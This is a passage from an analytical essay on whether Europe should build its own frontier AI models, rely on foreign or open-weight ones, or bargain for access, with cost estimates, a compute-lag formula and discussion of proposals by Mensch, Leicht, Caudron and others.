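Building frontier models in Europe would keep less of the money at home than this suggests. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, and chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. A European developer with similar accounts would send about 40 cents of every euro it earned to equipment makers, mostly Nvidia. The euro area also earned about $264 billion more from exporting information and communication services in 2025 than it paid to import them, though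 ECFR cautions that Ireland's role as a base for American companies distorts the figure.

Mensch's argument about control is stronger, because it holds even if European models earn little. It also suits Mistral, which sells an alternative to foreign models. The Europe 2031 group shares his fear of dependence but doubts that Europe can still compete in language models. It wants Europe to build data centres, in special zones with lighter rules, and to get guarantees of access to American models in return. Tech.eu reports that Aghion, Vestager and the other backers of the plan to raise Europe's share of compute to 15% also expect data centres to help Europe get access to frontier models.

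### The case for using foreign models

Von der Leyen took the other side in her State of the Union address in September, arguing that Europe would gain from using frontier AI and didn't need to build it. Max Junestrand, who runs the legal software company Legora, argues the same, according to Constantin. By November von der Leyen was saying the €500 billion should also pay for advanced European models, so the Commission now seems to want Europe to both use frontier AI and build it.

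Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, developed the argument in a report on 30 November. The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag* quotes him as saying that in the physical world "models and chips are not enough". A company also needs engineering knowledge, industrial data and a place where the AI will work, and he thinks Europe has all of these. He wants companies to share data under standard contracts that settle who owns the resulting models, and thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to act.

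Adoption figures support him. In 2025, 37% of EU businesses used AI, compared with 66% in Finland. If the rest of the EU caught up with Finland, the number of businesses using AI would grow by nearly four fifths, without anyone having to train a new model.

Bruegel (2024) made an economic argument against trying to catch up. A developer needs many large customers to recover the fixed cost of training, and the EU lacks both that market and the cloud companies that serve it. Publicly funded hardware would provide neither. Mistral's revenue has grown a lot since then but is still tiny compared with Anthropic's.

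Mensch calls the focus on industrial AI a trap, because whoever controls the underlying model controls the factory system built on it. How serious this risk is depends on how European companies lose access. A company that loses a closed model overnight can switch to an open-weight one it has already downloaded, and the best of those trail by only four months on average. Delayed access would be harder to deal with. If Washington let American companies use the best models a year before European ones, European companies would always compete with worse tools.

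Something like this happened on a small scale in June, when Washington restored Mythos 5 to selected American operators of critical infrastructure before it let anyone abroad use it again. Open-weight models are a poor replacement in cyber defence, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models at attacking Chrome. The case for relying on foreign models is therefore good for most office and factory work but weak for defending banks, power grids and ministries.

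### The case for leaving the race

Jo Caudron, a Belgium-based author and adviser on technology strategy, goes further than von der Leyen. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he objects to the whole contest for the most powerful model and wants Europe to compete on how widely society benefits from AI. He compares frontier models to Ferraris, which are no use for improving public transport in Paris. He argues that last year's models impressed everyone at the time and that most tasks haven't become harder since. He would have Europe rely largely on open-weight models.

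He also finds a contradiction in the Europe 2031 plan. If Europe fills its new data centres with Nvidia chips and American models, its efforts to catch up will make it more dependent on the United States. He thinks access guarantees would be worthless because American systems always remain under American law.

This is a good objection to renting closed models or American cloud services, but it is weaker against data centres in general. If a European company owns the chips and runs downloaded weights on them, the US government cannot switch the model off. American rules can still limit whom the company may serve and whether it can buy more chips. Caudron's plan also needs such data centres, because open-weight models run on chips.

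The weakest part of his argument is the claim that no superpower could use AI as a weapon against others without bringing down the world order. The June order cut off Europeans, though it wasn't intended to harm them. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls this "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy". The world order survived it easily, so fear of a collapse wouldn't stop Washington from cutting Europeans off again.

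One critic of Caudron's reliance on open weights otherwise agrees with him. The critic, a co-author of a proposal for a "CERN for AI", wrote in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they no longer support a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier, but also distrust strategies that depend on open models. They think Chinese open models are falling further behind and cite CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's four-month average suggests otherwise, and the evidence is too mixed to base a ten-year strategy on either view.

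### What a frontier attempt would cost

Estimates of the cost of catching up range from €115 billion to €1.6 trillion, mainly because they pay for different things:

| Source | Amount | Period | Per year | What it would pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keynes | €800 billion | 3 years | €267 billion | A frontier model |
| Leicht | $500 billion | 4 years | About €113 billion | A frontier project by several allied countries |
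| Von der Leyen | At least €500 billion | Not given | – | Chip factories, compute and models |
| Lagarde | €600 billion | 10 years | €60 billion | Compute |
| Aghion, Vestager and others | €1.6 trillion, mostly private | To 2030 | About €400 billion | 15% of the world's compute |
| CCIA Europe | €115 billion | 10 years | €11.5 billion | Sovereign AI |

The largest figure for a model alone appears in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, by the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes. She cites the estimate to dismiss it, attributing it only to "some" people who imagine the EU catching up and comparing them to a jogger who dreams of the Olympics. At November's exchange rate of about $1.10 to the euro, it is worth $880 billion, or more than twice as much per year as Leicht's estimate, the nearest one with a named author.

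The lag formula offers a way to test both. A developer that accepts being L years behind the leader needs this share of the leader's compute:

share of the leader's compute = 1 ÷ 15^L

The factor of 15 is the yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, a fivefold gain from more compute multiplied by a threefold gain from better methods. Suppose the leader spends $12 billion a year on research compute, as Anthropic did in early 2026, and that this grows 2.4-fold a year, the historical trend for training runs. It would spend $29 billion in 2027, $69 billion in 2028 and $166 billion in 2029, a total of $264 billion over the three years.

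| How far behind the leader | Share of the leader's compute | Cost at the 2026 rate | Total for 2027–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 100% | $12 billion | $264 billion |
| 3 months | 51% | $6 billion | $134 billion |
| 6 months | 26% | $3 billion | $68 billion |
| 12 months | 7% | $0.8 billion | $18 billion |

The total cost of catching up depends heavily on how fast spending grows. It would be $168 billion if spending grew 2.0-fold a year and $428 billion if it grew 2.9-fold, the ends of the interval for the historical trend. The table leaves out staff, data and the mistakes of a first-time team.

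Getting from $264 billion to €800 billion requires pessimistic assumptions. If Europe paid twice as much for compute as the leaders, as companies without private deals did in the estimates of Cottier and colleagues, its compute bill would be $528 billion, close to Leicht's figure. If staff and other costs made up 40% of the total, it would come to $880 billion, or exactly €800 billion. The exact result is a coincidence, but anyone who uses the €800 billion figure has to assume that Europe would match the leader completely, pay double for every chip-hour and have no customers paying for any of it.

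Europe probably couldn't spend €800 billion in three years. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Huawei's Horinger site, that money would pay for 23 GW of data centres. All the world's AI data centres came to about 30 GW at the start of 2026, and most new European sites couldn't open before 2030. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* assumed that a project using the whole American share of Nvidia's output would spend about $230 billion a year on hardware, less than the $293 billion a year Europe would have to spend. That estimate now looks low, since four American companies alone will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, but they are building for customers worldwide.

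Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, estimated that Europe needs €600 billion of compute over the next decade, according to Dagens PS's *EU satsar över 100 miljarder*. Her figure covers the capacity Europe will need to use AI, whoever makes the models, not the cost of building a European frontier model. Europe would have to spend much of it even if von der Leyen's September position prevailed.

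CCIA Europe is a trade body whose members come from outside the EU and are mostly American. Research it commissioned put the cost of sovereign AI at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. Its members would lose business if European governments bought from European suppliers, so it has a reason to make sovereignty look expensive. Even so, its annual figure is less than a twentieth of Keynes's. The CCIA figure covers sovereign AI in general, not a model that matches the American ones, so it can't support or refute an estimate of the cost of frontier AI.

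### Pooling the effort

No European country could pay for a frontier AI project alone, so its supporters look for partners. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, proposed a frontier AI partnership between several countries and cited the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

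Infostart's *Airbus-pillanat vagy digitális pénznyelő?* (2026) adds two discouraging cases, the search engine Quaero and the later European cloud project Gaia-X. Quaero was a Franco-German project of the mid-2000s that many people saw as Europe's answer to Google, but it never broke into the market. A frontier developer has enormous fixed costs, as Airbus does, but Airbus can sell an aircraft design for decades, while a leading model holds first place for weeks. A frontier developer also has to win customers, which CERN does not. The AI market's speed and strong competitors make it look more like the market Quaero entered.

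Leicht has described what a serious attempt to build frontier models would need. He would start with a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, since he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their security ties with Washington. The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent that, members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way they couldn't easily reverse. Leicht says readers may take his essay as a plan or as proof that the plan would never work.

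He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Tom Reed's interview with him for 80,000 Hours. At that rate, waiting from his June essay until the leaders' meeting in February 2027 would add more than $130 billion. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj admires the essay but warns that the $500 billion price may become an excuse for doing nothing. The table supports that worry, since by the formula a developer that stayed six months behind the leader would need only about a quarter as much compute.

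Europe has so far agreed to something much smaller. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that several countries will set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners. The lab is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, about what Anthropic spends on research compute in a month. By the table's method, staying twelve months behind the leader would cost about $1.9 billion in 2027, before staff and data, so the money would last a little over half a year. The lab would also compete for the same engineers as Mistral, which already has a model twelve months behind the leader.

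### Bargaining with lithography and data centres

Europe could also bargain for access with the assets it already has, above all ASML's lithography machines. In 2024 the Netherlands supplied 21% of China's imports of chipmaking equipment and Japan 30%, according to ECFR. The G7, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan together supplied 81%.

These figures measure leverage over Beijing. The Dutch government's strongest leverage over Washington is its cooperation in restricting ASML's sales to China, and it could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. China imported about $47 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, so the Dutch share was worth about $10 billion. Dutch suppliers lose some of that business whenever the government tightens its export rules.

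A threat to stop supplying TSMC or Samsung would be much less credible, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that European data centres need, and the machines it already owns would keep working for some time. The leverage over China is also shrinking, as the coalition's share of Chinese imports is down from 89% a decade earlier. ECFR warns that restrictions push Beijing to make its own machines.

Leicht would rather allied countries bargain for access to American frontier models than build their own. In the interview with Reed, he proposed that they supply data centres, components and advanced manufacturing while the United States builds the models. Under a "compute-for-access" deal, a country would host American data centres in exchange for guaranteed use of the models that run in them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* explains that allied factories would have to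 be modern enough to work closely with frontier AI, because otherwise the United States would rebuild the capacity at home and its allies would lose their bargaining power.

Such a deal would be hard to enforce. Leicht himself wrote after the June shutdown that no rational economic incentive truly binds the present US administration. Still, a government that hosts a large data centre can respond to a broken promise by, for example, limiting the centre's power supply, while one that only buys subscriptions has no such option. The deal would probably protect better against slow discrimination than against another sudden order, which Commerce could issue before telling anyone in The Hague or Brussels.

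### If Europe spends heavily and falls short

Meta and xAI have not led Epoch AI's index despite their spending. Meta planned capital spending of $115–135 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion on its operations in 2025. Both had a model by August 2026 that matched GPT-5 on the index, so the blogger Nick Stevens, who cites the two companies as a warning, is too harsh in finding that neither has a frontier model. Leicht concludes from the same two companies that there is little business in being second-best. Both could also decide faster than a European programme that needs the agreement of 27 governments.

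A failed European attempt would still leave data centres and engineers who had learned to manage large training runs. The project could rent out the data centres, as SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but chips lose roughly a third of their value each year and the most likely tenants would be American. The company might not stay European. Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known model developer, in April 2026. A government that finances a laboratory would need a share in it or a veto to prevent such a sale.

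The largest loss would come from aiming too high. By the formula, a project that paid for enough compute to match the leaders but ended up twelve months behind would have spent about fifteen times as much as one that aimed to be twelve months behind from the start.
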